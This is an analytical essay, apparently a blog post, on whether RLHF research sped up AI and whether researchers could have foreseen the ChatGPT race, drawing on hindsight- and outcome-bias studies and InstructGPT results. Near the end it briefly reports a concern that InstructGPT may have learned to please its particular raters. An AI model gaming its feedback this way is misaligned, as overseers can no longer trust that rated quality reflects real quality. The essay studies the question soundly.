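If RLHF came two years early and powerful AI came only a few days early, researchers who build on RLHF gain almost two years. But if powerful AI also came two years early, they gain nothing and everyone else loses two years. So Christiano can consistently say that RLHF was inevitable and that doing it early was worthwhile, provided that it brought powerful AI forward by much less time than RLHF itself was brought forward. That seems likely enough, since RLHF is only one of many things that powerful AI requires, but his defence still depends on the size of the acceleration.

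Some people doubt that an early start gains any time. One commenter under Ngo's essay argued that companies will always work on faults that are easy to see, because such faults hurt their products. Researchers would have the same number of months to learn from the solution whenever it arrived, and could spend the earlier years on problems that companies ignore. Another commenter replied that this assumes AI development will pause until the fault is fixed. A company may notice a fault and put staff on it without anyone being alarmed enough to pause development. If nobody pauses, researchers who start earlier do get more time.

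Christiano himself raised a more damaging doubt. He said he found one argument against the work's impact most compelling, which was that most of the follow-up research didn't work well on GPT-3 and seemed to start working only later. He had expected methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, to become interesting with Curie, one of the smaller GPT-3 models, but he was off by about two orders of magnitude. He admitted that researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches better suited to small models.

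If the follow-up work couldn't begin until much larger models existed, and somebody else would have had RLHF working by then, the value of *d* hardly matters. The early start gave researchers some practice running experiments with human feedback, but few extra months of the follow-up work that was supposed to justify it. Christiano could not have known this in 2017, and his mistake about model size was an ordinary scientific one. The mistake weakens his claim about what the research achieved more than it weakens the case for having tried it.

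## The view that the work was a reasonable decision when it was made

A person can accept that RLHF sped up AI, even by a lot, and still think that the researchers who developed it made a sensible decision. Some say that nobody could have known how large the effect would be. Others say that the researchers expected some acceleration and were right to accept it in return for safer AI. The two arguments are hard to combine, because researchers who had no idea how large the acceleration might be can't easily claim to have weighed it against the gain in safety.

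### What OpenAI expected from ChatGPT

The people who built ChatGPT say its success surprised them. About three months after the release, Will Douglas Heaven interviewed four OpenAI employees for MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built from the people who made it* (2023). Liam Fedus, a scientist who worked on ChatGPT, said, "We didn’t want to oversell it as a big fundamental advance." Jan Leike said he would love to understand why it had spread so fast. According to Futurism's report on the same interviews, John Schulman had expected it to "gain a following", but not to become so popular with the general public.

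Their surprise was probably real. All of them already knew the outcome, but hindsight bias normally pushes people to claim that they saw it coming. They also had little reason to hide any foresight in early 2023, when the product's success reflected well on them.

This is a good answer to anyone who says that RLHF researchers should have predicted the ChatGPT boom. If the team that built the product couldn't predict its popularity, Christiano could hardly have done so in 2017. But the team was surprised by how many people wanted ChatGPT. Fedus said a private trial had already given them some confidence that people would like it. A critic can therefore still make the more modest claim that researchers should have known that more useful models might attract money and competitors.

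At least one company seems to have recognised that danger before ChatGPT came out. According to a commenter under *What just happened?*, Anthropic already had a usable version of Claude and held it back because it feared speeding up the race. The commenter was relying on acquaintances and an interview with Dario Amodei, and wanted confirmation from someone with less at stake. If the story is true, people at Anthropic could worry about setting off a boom without having to predict that one would happen.

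### Accepting some acceleration in return for safety

Geoffrey Irving worked on RLHF at both OpenAI and DeepMind. In a post about joining the UK government's AI Security Institute, which Ngo quotes, he wrote that technical safety work inside AI companies both improves safety and speeds up AI. He had hoped the benefits would outweigh the risks, and he still thought the arguments for this were correct in many cases, but he found them "uneasy to live in day to day".

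Christiano writes in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought it was impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments, so they took no interest in what might go wrong if it worked. He wanted to build a simple version of RLHF so that people would start working on its deeper faults. He argued that it is hard to interest anyone in a speculative fault of RLHF when nobody has built RLHF and existing models have plenty of ordinary faults. A working system would also show which worries were real. In his view, much of the earlier alignment research was necessary only if RLHF turned out to need far too much human feedback.

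Leike has also treated RLHF as a method that will need replacing. While still at OpenAI, he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he didn't think RLHF would scale, because it only works if people can tell which of two answers is better. He said this after ChatGPT's release, so it is weak evidence of what he believed when he started, but it fits Christiano's account of RLHF as a first step.

Christiano also thought it was unwise to delay AI by leaving it bad at doing what people want. He compared this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public resists new ones. But he accepted that if training AI on human judgments can never work for powerful systems, most of the benefits he hoped for aren't real, which would be "a pretty powerful argument against RLHF". He didn't believe that such training could never work, and he thought the main questions were still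 open.

Sam Marks of Anthropic made a fuller defence in his 2026 reply to *What just happened?*. As he read Ngo's history of Christiano's decisions, he kept thinking that he would have made the same ones.

Marks thought it "basically inevitable" that progress in alignment would make AI easier to sell. Many of the most obvious faults in AI products are alignment faults, and he expected research on deeper problems to usually make current models behave better too. If he is right, anyone who objects to all acceleration has to object to nearly all successful alignment research. That is a strong reply to critics who show only that RLHF helped sales, but it doesn't help anyone choose between a method that adds a lot of safety and a little revenue and one that does the reverse.

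Marks also argued that researchers have to study simple methods before complicated ones. Suppose a team trains a model using debate in front of human judges, and the model's answers improve. The judges' decisions are a kind of human feedback, so that feedback alone might explain the improvement. To find out, the team needs to compare the model with one trained by ordinary RLHF. Ngo replied that researchers learn very little by asking only whether a method works, and that he would rather they studied debate as Darwin studied beetles, out of curiosity. But a curious researcher would also want to know whether the debating made any difference, so Marks's argument is stronger.

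However, researchers only need RLHF in the laboratory to make this kind of comparison. Christiano recalls that his team polished its follow-up paper until the method seemed ready for production, and that some members then began applying it to OpenAI's products. He valued the practical experience, and using the method in products may reveal faults that laboratory tests don't. But the need for a simple method to compare against can't justify applying RLHF to products, which probably did more to speed up AI than the early experiments did.

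Marks asked Ngo for a fuller account of the benefits and listed several ways in which the current situation is better than it might have been. Current AI systems could do a lot of damage but mostly don't. They write out their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor. They are also somewhat useful for work that is hard to check, such as investigating how another AI behaves. Marks hopes that each generation of AI will help people make the next one safe, and if that plan has any chance of working, even small improvements in today's models are valuable.

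Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected, but he attributed most of them to luck. Marks accepted that luck had played a large part. But a judge who gives researchers no credit for good results they didn't foresee has no obvious reason to blame them for bad results they also didn't foresee. This is part of the problem philosophers call moral luck.

Marks attributes much of this good fortune to companies building AI out of language models. Irving and Amodei pushed their companies in that direction, so a defender can give them some of the credit, but must then accept that they also helped speed up language models. Even if the benefits outweighed the harms, that would show only that the research turned out well, not that it was a sensible decision in 2017.

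### Forecasting an effect and recognising a risk

A family buys fire insurance on its house because a fire is possible and would ruin them. They don't expect the house to burn down this year, and they are very probably right.

The same distinction limits how much OpenAI's surprise can excuse. Imagine a researcher in 2018 deciding whether to develop a method like RLHF. She thinks it will probably bring powerful AI forward by 3 days. But she also sees a 5 per cent chance that it will set off a commercial race and bring powerful AI forward by 300 days. These figures are invented, and they treat every lost day as equally bad. The expected acceleration is:

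0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 300 = 2.85 + 15 = 17.85 days

The unlikely race accounts for 15 of those days, or about 84 per cent of the total. If she considers only the most likely outcome, she will answer "3 days", which will be right 19 times out of 20 but is about a sixth of the expected total.

Suppose she thinks the safety gains are worth as much as a delay of 10 days. The project looks worthwhile if she compares that with the likely speedup of 3 days, but not if she compares it with the expected speedup of almost 18. If she went ahead and a race followed, she could truthfully say that she hadn't expected it. But by her own figures, going ahead would have been a poor decision whether or not a race followed.

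Safety researchers can't easily reject this reasoning, because many of them use it to explain why AI deserves so much attention. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4 per cent in the next year and 15 per cent in the next three. He called these estimates subjective beliefs and didn't claim to have a model that could produce precise numbers. A commercial race is a much smaller harm than permanently losing control of AI, so it deserves less weight at the same probability. But someone who thinks a 4 per cent chance of catastrophe is a reason to act can't dismiss a 5 per cent chance of a race just because a race is unlikely.

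Researchers who recognise a risk in a project don't always have to abandon it, since doing the work more quietly may be enough. Christiano recalls that when he joined OpenAI in 2017, he considered using feedback generated by an algorithm to show that an AI could learn from a practical amount of it. Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that going straight to human feedback would be more compelling. A less compelling demonstration might have taught the team many of the same lessons while attracting fewer imitators, or it might only have delayed the human version by a few months. By Christiano's account, they chose based on how persuasive the result would be, and he doesn't mention that they considered acceleration.

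All of this assumes that a careful person in 2017 would have thought a race likely enough to worry about. Ngo became less sure of that when a commenter told him that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, had liked an early RLHF paper, and he said it moved him a little towards thinking the work was "a reasonable bet at the time". That may be too generous, because Yudkowsky praised the researchers for measuring where their method broke down, which has little to do with the method's commercial effects.

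### Whether researchers can trust their own weighing

Ngo's complaint that people settle on whichever guess suits them applies to this kind of calculation too. In the invented example, if the researcher wants the job, she can justify taking it without making an absurd assumption. If she lowers the chance of a race from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the expected cost falls to about 6 days and she should go ahead. The break-even point is about 2.4 per cent, and nobody in 2018 could have told 1 per cent from 5. She could also keep the 5 per cent chance of a race and add an equal chance that the safety gains will be worth 300 days instead of 10. Their expected value then rises to 24.5 days, which also makes the project look worthwhile.

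In the comments under *What just happened?*, Ngo proposed that when people defend their work with claims about what would have happened without it, and those claims are very hard to evaluate, others should treat the defence as rationalization by default. He would exempt people who had shown a lot of integrity, for example enough for others to trust them to expose wrongdoing by their employer.

A commenter Ngo calls Lukas agreed that such reasoning is difficult and that rationalization is "probably not rare", but wrote, "I don’t see a great alternative." He preferred that people try honestly to predict the results of their actions, even though some would fool themselves. He thought a community strict enough to prevent this would demand too much conformity and rule out too many good projects. Ngo answered that people whose strategy has failed should find another or "go sit on a beach somewhere".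 Lukas thought the alignment community's work did considerably more good than harm, so things would be worse if everyone in it stopped. Both were now making claims about what would happen if people stopped working, the sort of claim Ngo wants to discourage.

Even the charge that safety researchers achieved the opposite of their goals depends on what their work is compared with. One commenter in the same discussion said the charge would be fair if, without these researchers, alignment would be in better shape at today's level of capability. Hardly anyone in the exchange seemed to believe that. Another commenter preferred to compare what happened with similar strategies the researchers could have followed, such as staying out of AI companies, and found the charge more plausible on that basis.

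As a substitute for the calculation, Ngo suggests that people assume they are choosing for a much wider group than themselves, because others will copy them or reason the same way. Someone who assumes this could not justify joining a race by saying that one more person makes no difference. But a commenter who supports working at AI companies imagined that everyone worried about AI had left the field 15 years ago, and concluded that other companies would have built AI anyway, with less care. Lukas pointed out that the commenter had applied Ngo's own principle and reached the opposite conclusion.

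Marks suggested comparing safety researchers at AI companies to engineers who make weapons more accurate in order to spare civilians, knowing that accuracy also makes an army more effective. Ngo liked the comparison and extended it. He imagined people in 1905 who want to prevent a great war, join the weapons laboratories, and make weapons so precise that governments invest heavily in them. Newcomers who want to prevent war then learn that the way to do it is to work on weapons. In his view, such a movement can no longer tell its sincere members from those who are fooling themselves. The story shows how a series of defensible decisions can lead to an outcome that none of these people wanted. But it doesn't show that any particular engineer reasoned badly. To show that, a critic would have to examine the engineer's own arguments.

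Colleagues can sometimes reject a bad argument without working out what would have happened otherwise. One commenter, who was on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team at the time, remembers telling everyone involved in WebGPT that looking things up online was obviously not a good reason to expect models to be more honest. The commenter recalled this in 2026 and may remember the objection as stronger than it was, but it didn't depend on knowing what ChatGPT would do.

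Another commenter thought that people who fear rationalization should favour standard, formal methods, because others can check the work. They can at least check an expected-value calculation if its author writes down the numbers. Similarly, Ngo wants people who make complicated decisions to say publicly which beliefs those decisions rest on, and to admit it when the beliefs turn out to be wrong. He complains that Christiano didn't write up his case for RLHF at the time, which made it hard for anyone to criticise. A researcher who had written in 2018 that the chance of starting a race was 1 per cent might have heard from a colleague who thought it was 5 per cent.

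## How far knowing the outcome distorts judgment

Without a written estimate from the time, people who judge the RLHF research have to reconstruct, years later, how likely a commercial race looked. Psychologists have been testing how well people reconstruct earlier odds since 1972, with cases involving diplomatic visits, a colonial war and heart surgery. Their experiments did not deal with RLHF, so they show only which mistakes are likely in this dispute and roughly how large they tend to be.

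### Remembering one's own forecasts

In February 1972, just before Richard Nixon visited China, students in Israel estimated the chances of fifteen possible results, such as Nixon meeting Mao Zedong at least once or calling the trip a success. Students also rated fifteen possible results of his visit to the Soviet Union that May. Fischhoff and Beyth later asked the students, who had not been told to expect a memory test, to remember their estimates or work out what they must have been (*I Knew It Would Happen*, 1974). The students then said which events they thought had happened.

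Most of the students remembered their forecasts as more accurate than they were. Two weeks after making them, 67 per cent tended to overstate the chances they had given to events they believed had happened, and after three to six months 84 per cent did. The bias was much weaker for events they thought had not happened, with only 57 per cent tending to understate the chances they had given.

These percentages count how many people leaned one way, without showing how far. For the size of the distortion, Fischhoff and Beyth fitted lines to the median answers, in percentages:

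Believed to have happened: remembered chance = 54 + 0.37 × original chance

Believed not to have happened: remembered chance = 7 + 0.63 × original chance

Someone who had given an event a 30 per cent chance would typically remember having given it about 65 per cent if it happened, and about 26 per cent if it didn't. These figures are rough, because some of the medians came from five or fewer judgments. Only 53 per cent of the original students were present for the second session, though others replied by post.

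By the students' own account, 10 per cent of the events they had originally called impossible took place. Yet hardly any of the events they remembered calling unlikely had happened. Fischhoff and Beyth thought that misremembering forecasts in this way would stop people learning from their mistakes. Someone who gave an event a 30 per cent chance but remembers saying 50 may resolve to prepare for events they rate at 50 per cent, and will again be unprepared when one they rate at 30 per cent happens.

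Another 64 students, who had made no forecasts, estimated what they would have predicted. They showed much the same bias, so making an explicit forecast seems to have done little to reduce the others' bias. Even if Oliver Habryka and Paul Christiano took clear positions on RLHF before ChatGPT, they may therefore misremember those positions.

### Estimating what other people could have known

Anyone who blames researchers for a lack of foresight has to estimate what those researchers could have foreseen. Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003) tested this kind of estimate with a passage of about 150 words on the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. It describes the Gurkhas as few but brave, and the British commanders as used to fighting on plains.

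One group of students read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence saying how the war had ended, with a different ending for each group. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the passage.

| Ending | Average estimate without knowing the ending | Average estimate after reading that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
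| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Each ending seemed more likely to the students who thought it had happened, although three of the four were false. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment with 367 students, adding a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, students who thought they knew the ending rated it more likely than students who didn't, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Only 2.1 per cent of the students who thought they knew the ending gave it a probability of 100 per cent.

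Knowing the ending also changed which facts students thought mattered. On a seven-point scale, students who had read of a British victory rated the relevance of the passage's statement that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" at 5.78, while those who had read of a Gurkha victory rated it at 4.11. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter on the attack on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." Someone who searches OpenAI's early papers today for signs of a commercial race faces the same problem. A remark that human feedback makes a model more useful now looks like a warning, but a reader in 2019 would have seen it among many other remarks that turned out to be unimportant.

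Raising an estimate after learning the outcome can be reasonable. Fischhoff imagines someone who knows of four identical wars, two of which the Gurkhas won. If the Gurkhas win a fifth, that person should raise the estimate of their chances in such wars above 50 per cent. So the first experiment couldn't prove that the students had made a mistake.

In his next two experiments, Fischhoff asked students what people would think without knowing the ending, and he had real answers to compare with their responses. Trying to set the outcome aside made little difference. In one experiment, 80 students read an ending and tried to answer as they would have if they hadn't known it. Their estimates for the reported ending averaged 9.2 points higher than those of students who hadn't known it. In the other, 94 students tried to guess the answers of students elsewhere who had not read any ending. Those who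 knew an ending guessed 8.7 points higher than those who didn't.

The last experiment comes closest to the situation of RLHF's critics, who also estimate what other people would have expected. But the students had no stake in the Gurkha war and knew almost nothing else about it. Habryka and Richard Ngo know the field well, argued about it as events unfolded and care how the argument ends. Their knowledge might reduce the bias, but their stake in the result might increase it.

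### Average effects and repeat experiments

Paul Slovic and Fischhoff extended this work to scientific results in 1977. In their study, as described in *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023), all the participants read how an experiment worked. Some also read its actual result, while others considered that result only as a possibility. People who knew the result found it less surprising and thought it more likely to recur if somebody repeated the experiment. RLHF's success was also a scientific result, so people who now find it obvious that human feedback would make chatbots much better may be making the same mistake.

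Psychologists compare experiments that use different scales by dividing the gap between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers vary. They call the result *d*. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) pooled 95 studies and found an average *d* of 0.39. An earlier analysis, *The Hindsight Bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), found an average correlation of 0.17 across 122 studies, which converts to a *d* of about 0.35.

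Knowing the outcome has a modest effect on judgment. If answers follow a bell curve and *d* is 0.39, a randomly chosen person who knows the outcome will give a higher estimate than one who doesn't about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if knowing made no difference. Hindsight bias is therefore a poor explanation for any particular critic's opinion, since many people who know an outcome judge it no differently from people who don't.

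Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated two of the classic experiments with much larger samples. They repeated the experiment in which Fischhoff's students tried to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, using 890 participants, and found an average effect size (*d*) of 0.60. They also repeated the experiment on scientific results, using 608 participants, and found an effect size of 0.40.

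Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025) later repeated the first of those experiments in a preregistered study of 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between people who knew the ending and people who didn't. The pooled *d* across all comparisons was only 0.12. Its reported interval, 0.07 to 0.37, is not centred on 0.12, so one of the figures may be a misprint. Fischhoff's design divides participants among several endings, so each comparison uses only part of the sample and can easily miss a modest effect. Still, a *d* of 0.12 is far below what Chen and colleagues found with the same experiment, and nothing in the two results explains the gap.

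FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a second failed replication, by Pinto in 2024. Pinto's study and Seda and colleagues' are very probably versions of the same one. Both added questions about symptoms of depression, and the sentence the atlas quotes from Pinto matches one in Seda and colleagues' abstract almost word for word. Seda and colleagues also write that Fischhoff's experiment had only one published replication. The fairer tally therefore seems to be one success and one failure.

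### Scientists' own results and written histories

Scientists might be better at remembering what they expected from their own research than students are at imagining that they don't know about a distant war. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* summarises a relevant 2026 study by Hartmut Blank and colleagues. Preregistration means recording the research question and planned analysis before seeing any results. Its supporters argue that this stops researchers from convincing themselves that they expected whatever they found. If so, scientists who preregister should be more willing to admit that a result surprised them.

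Blank and colleagues asked 351 people presenting posters at conferences how much they had expected their results. The answers had almost no correlation (−0.01) with whether the presenters had preregistered. The researchers said this had surprised them at first, and concluded that psychologists had overestimated how general hindsight bias is.

The correlation alone doesn't establish that conclusion. Presenters who had preregistered and presenters who hadn't might have exaggerated equally, and nobody can tell without comparing their answers with their original expectations. But the result is evidence against assuming that researchers misremember their expectations just because they know the outcome. Christiano's knowledge of ChatGPT is therefore not enough to discredit his account of what he expected from RLHF.

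Hindsight can also shape the accounts that later readers learn from. *What Determines Hindsight Bias in Written Work?* (Meuer and colleagues, 2022) reports hindsight bias in Wikipedia articles on a variety of events. It also reports three experiments in which participants wrote or edited articles. In these, the bias depended on how strongly an event made people want to explain it and on how much information they had about its causes. Content rules like those Wikipedia gives its editors had no clear effect.

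People are eager to explain ChatGPT's success, and former insiders have offered many causes, so the histories by Karen Hao, Sebastian Mallaby and Ngo probably contain some hindsight bias. Readers can still trust the dated emails, papers and interviews these histories quote, but should be more careful about how the histories connect them into a story.

### Good decisions that turn out badly

Even someone who knew exactly what the researchers had expected might judge them unfairly because of outcome bias. Baron and Hershey tested for this by giving participants all the information that the decision-maker had, so that the outcome could add nothing relevant to judging the decision.

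In one experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 ("incorrect and inexcusable") to 3 (the opposite decision would have been inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. Students rated the physician's decision to operate 0.85 on average when told that the operation had succeeded, and −0.05 when told that the man had died.

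Each student rated both versions of every case, at separate points in the questionnaire. Many said they had remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. Even so, students rated the version that ended in success higher in 44 per cent of pairs and the version that ended in failure higher in 9 per cent. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, yet those seven still gave higher ratings to decisions that had turned out well.

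Medical cases are complicated, and students may have suspected that a physician whose patient died had overlooked something. In another experiment, 40 people therefore rated choices between simple gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. In one case, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his decision to gamble 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

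Baron and Hershey's participants also judged the decision maker by the results of choices he hadn't made. When he took the 200 dollars, they rated his choice 15.1 if he then learned that the gamble would have lost, and 9.3 if he learned that it would have won. Critics and defenders of RLHF also compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, but they can only guess at the alternative. A critic who imagines that AI would have stayed slow and quiet without RLHF will think worse of the decision than a defender who imagines careless companies making the same progress with worse methods. If critics and defenders react like the participants, their views of how well the researchers reasoned in 2017 will depend partly on these guesses.

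Baron and Hershey's samples were small, but a much larger replication found the same effect. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) gave the heart surgery case to 692 people online. Each person read only one version, so nobody could repeat an earlier answer. On average, people rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure (*d* = 1.10). When the patient made the decision, *d* was 0.77. Both effects are much larger than the average for hindsight bias, though they come from a single story. Nobody rated the decision without knowing the outcome, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap came from praise for success and how much from blame for failure.

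Most of Baron and Hershey's eight students accepted that outcomes shouldn't count when judging a decision, but most participants in Aiyer and colleagues' replication thought they should. Only 44 said outcomes shouldn't count, and even they rated successes higher, with a *d* of 0.64. So people who judge RLHF partly by its results may be making a mistake by their own standards, or they may believe that results matter. Telling the second group about outcome bias won't settle the disagreement, because it is about what makes a decision good.

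Participants who read about a success were also slightly more likely to think that most people would have chosen the operation. Outcomes can affect what seems normal as well as what seems wise, so knowing the outcome could also bias a comparison between the safety researchers and a typical careful colleague.

### Why a known outcome comes to seem obvious

Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias*, explain how learning the correct answer can change someone's memory of a guess. A woman guesses that a piano has 50 keys and then learns that it has 88. Later she can't quite recall her guess, so she reconstructs it. One theory is that she starts from 88, knows her guess was lower, and stops adjusting too soon, at about 80. Another is that the correct answer guides her search through memory, so she finds mostly facts that fit it.

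A 2023 experiment by Groß and colleagues, described in *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (Kreis, Hermann and colleagues, 2025), found that people misremembered their earlier estimates even when they had learned the true values only for other, similar things. The same people became better at estimating things they had not seen before. On this view, hindsight bias is a side effect of learning. A machine learning researcher who has worked with chatbots for years understands RLHF better than anyone did in 2017, and may find it hard to imagine not understanding it.

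People also look for causes, and a good explanation makes an outcome seem more predictable. Bernstein and colleagues describe an experiment by Yopchick and Kim in which participants read about an invented battle. The participants showed hindsight bias only when the account contained a fact that could explain the result, such as the winner's better discipline. When the disciplined side lost, the bias reversed, and participants thought uninformed people would have considered the result less likely than its opposite.

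RLHF made ChatGPT easier to use, its ease of use attracted the public, and the public's interest alarmed Google. In hindsight, each step seems to follow from the one before, but a person in 2019 would have had to predict all three. If each step had a 50 per cent chance given the one before, the whole sequence had a 12.5 per cent chance. Fischhoff compares explaining a known outcome to solving a maze backwards from the exit, which hides most of the wrong turns.

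Repetition also seems to increase hindsight bias. Bernstein and colleagues cite an experiment in which people showed more of it after receiving the correct answer three times than after receiving it once. Anyone who works in AI has heard of ChatGPT's success far more than three times.

Wanting to protect oneself can have the opposite effect. Bernstein and colleagues describe a theory of "defensive processing", in which people see a bad result as less predictable to avoid thinking that their own bad decision caused it. A safety researcher who regrets the race therefore has a motive to remember it as a surprise. Someone who warned against the work has a motive to remember the race as foreseeable, because that makes the warning look wise.

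### What reduces the bias

Fischhoff's review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), concluded that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, while helping them reconstruct how things looked in the past might do some good. An earlier overview, *On Being Wise After the Event* (Blank, Musch and Pohl, 2007), reports somewhat better results from making people think about what else could have happened, but notes that a sizeable reduction usually takes great effort. So Ngo and Christiano may still be subject to hindsight bias even where they acknowledge the danger.

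The best-known remedy is to argue for an outcome that didn't occur. Munnich and colleagues recount that Slovic and Fischhoff asked some people who knew a scientific result to explain how the study could have come out the other way. This reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

Thinking of too many alternatives can backfire. Munnich and colleagues describe an experiment in which Sanna and colleagues asked some people for two thoughts about how the Gurkha war could have ended differently and others for ten. The second group judged a different ending less likely than the first group did, apparently because they struggled to come up with ten thoughts and took the difficulty as a sign that the ending was far-fetched. Alternatives also seem to work better when they are easy to imagine. Basketball fans who enjoyed thinking hard judged a division more evenly after considering another strong team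 as the winner than after considering a weak one.

Munnich and colleagues may have removed hindsight bias by accident. They asked 112 people online and then 166 students about four psychological studies, and told some of them the results. Every participant had to explain a different result before rating how surprising the real one was and how likely it was to recur. Knowing the real result made little reliable difference to either rating. The researchers suspect that explaining a different result corrected the bias, but because every participant did this, they had no comparison group and can't rule out that the bias was weak from the start.

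A critic could describe two plausible ways RLHF might have stayed unimportant. Supervised fine-tuning might have proved good enough for a popular chatbot, or the public might have tried ChatGPT for a week and lost interest. Someone who believes the race was inevitable could likewise describe two ways it might not have happened, at least for several years. OpenAI might have kept its chatbot private, or Google might have decided not to respond. Both exercises would make the known outcome seem less inevitable, though neither would show what would have happened otherwise.

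Outcome bias may need a different remedy. Aiyer and colleagues cite work by Sezer and colleagues in which people relied less on outcomes if they considered the decision-maker's intentions before judging the decision. For RLHF, this would mean reading the 2017 paper's stated purpose before learning what followed ChatGPT. Reading in that order could favour the researchers, because a stated purpose may be sincere, self-serving or both. People should therefore also look at what the researchers knew and did.

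### How the bias can help both sides

Hindsight bias can make the AI race seem foreseeable, which helps the safety researchers' critics, but it can also make the race seem inevitable, which helps their defenders. Defenders who attribute the critics' view to hindsight bias should therefore expect the same objection to their own.

People can also see an outcome as inevitable without seeing it as foreseeable. Blank, Musch and Pohl cite a study of Leipzig's failed bid for the Olympic Games in which people came to see the outcome as both inevitable and unforeseeable. That combination would be convenient for a safety researcher, since it implies that the researcher made no difference and could not have known what would happen. It could also be true, because a race might have been certain to start sooner or later for reasons that nobody understood in 2017. Rothfeld, Bayen and Schaper (2026), in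 *Depressive Symptoms and Cognitions of Foreseeability and Inevitability of Personal Events*, note that thoughts such as "I didn't see it coming" and "It was bound to happen" can help people manage their emotions, so people who find such thoughts comforting have some reason to examine them more closely.

If the AI race was bound to happen whatever safety researchers did, it was easier to foresee, but the researchers did less to cause it. A critic who says both that everybody could see the race coming and that it would never have happened without RLHF needs separate evidence for each claim.

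The experiments also give some idea how much the bias could change a verdict. Fischhoff's students who didn't know how a psychotherapy case had ended gave one unlikely ending a chance of about 6 per cent. Students who thought that ending had happened gave it 12 per cent, and those who tried to ignore what they had learned gave it almost 20. On average in his first experiment, learning an outcome roughly doubled the odds that people gave it.

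That could easily reverse a close decision. The invented researcher of 2018 expects RLHF to bring powerful AI forward by 3 days, or by 300 if it sets off a race, and she thinks the safety gains are worth a speed-up of 10 days. If the chance of a race is 1.5 per cent on the evidence available to her, the expected speed-up is about 7.5 days, and she is right to go ahead. Someone who looks back after a race and doubles the odds will put the chance at about 3 per cent and the expected speed-up at almost 12 days, and will conclude that she should have stopped.

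A defender of the researchers can misjudge by a similar amount. Suppose the evidence supports a 50 per cent chance that another company would have started the race within a year without any help from safety researchers. If hindsight doubles the odds, the defender will put that chance at about 67 per cent. The apparent chance that the researchers' work brought the race forward by more than a year then falls from 50 per cent to 33, which reduces their apparent responsibility by a third.

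However, a bias of this size can't explain every disagreement. Doubling the odds raises a probability of 5 per cent to a little under 10, which is still far too low to support the claim that "everybody should have known". A critic who thinks a race was 90 per cent likely from the start must have other reasons, good or bad, and replying "hindsight bias" doesn't answer them.

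## How much acceleration can be traced to the techniques

Judging what RLHF caused requires a close look at what happened after ChatGPT, unlike judging what people could have foreseen. RLHF sped up AI through ChatGPT only if it made the product better, the better product attracted more users, those users attracted money, and the money produced more capable AI sooner. Other causes contributed at every step, so RLHF may have had a large effect on the product but a small one on the pace of AI progress.

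### From RLHF to better answers

The InstructGPT paper has the most careful measurements. In *What just happened?*, Ngo cites its main chart and mistakenly claims that the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat a much larger supervised model. According to the paper's text, the model it beat was plain GPT-3, which has a separate entry in the chart. The chart uses a supervised model with 175 billion parameters as its baseline, showing how often raters preferred each other model's answers to the baseline's. Ouyang and colleagues chose that baseline because its performance was near the middle of the range. The small InstructGPT also beat GPT-3 when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt.

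Only a comparison with a supervised model can show what RLHF added. When the InstructGPT paper compared models of equal size, raters preferred InstructGPT to the supervised model 73.4 per cent of the time. This counts against Christiano's claim that imitation works nearly as well as RLHF.

The formula that turns a gap in scores into a probability of preference also works backwards, which gives a rough way to divide the improvement between the two stages of training:

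InstructGPT's lead over plain GPT-3: ln(0.85 / 0.15) ≈ 1.73 points

InstructGPT's lead over supervised GPT-3: ln(0.734 / 0.266) ≈ 1.02 points

By this estimate, RLHF supplied about 59 per cent of the improvement and supervised fine-tuning the rest. But raters preferred InstructGPT to a well-prompted GPT-3 only 71 per cent of the time, a lead of 0.90 points. Together, these figures imply that the prompted model was slightly better than the supervised one, whereas Ouyang and colleagues rank them the other way round. Either order is within the margins of error, so RLHF's share can only be put at somewhere around half.

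Ngo mentions that the researcher Beth Barnes thinks InstructGPT may have learned to please its particular raters. OpenAI tested for this with contractors who had produced none of the training data, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training contractors did. Both groups came from the same staffing companies, though, so the test only partly addresses her concern.

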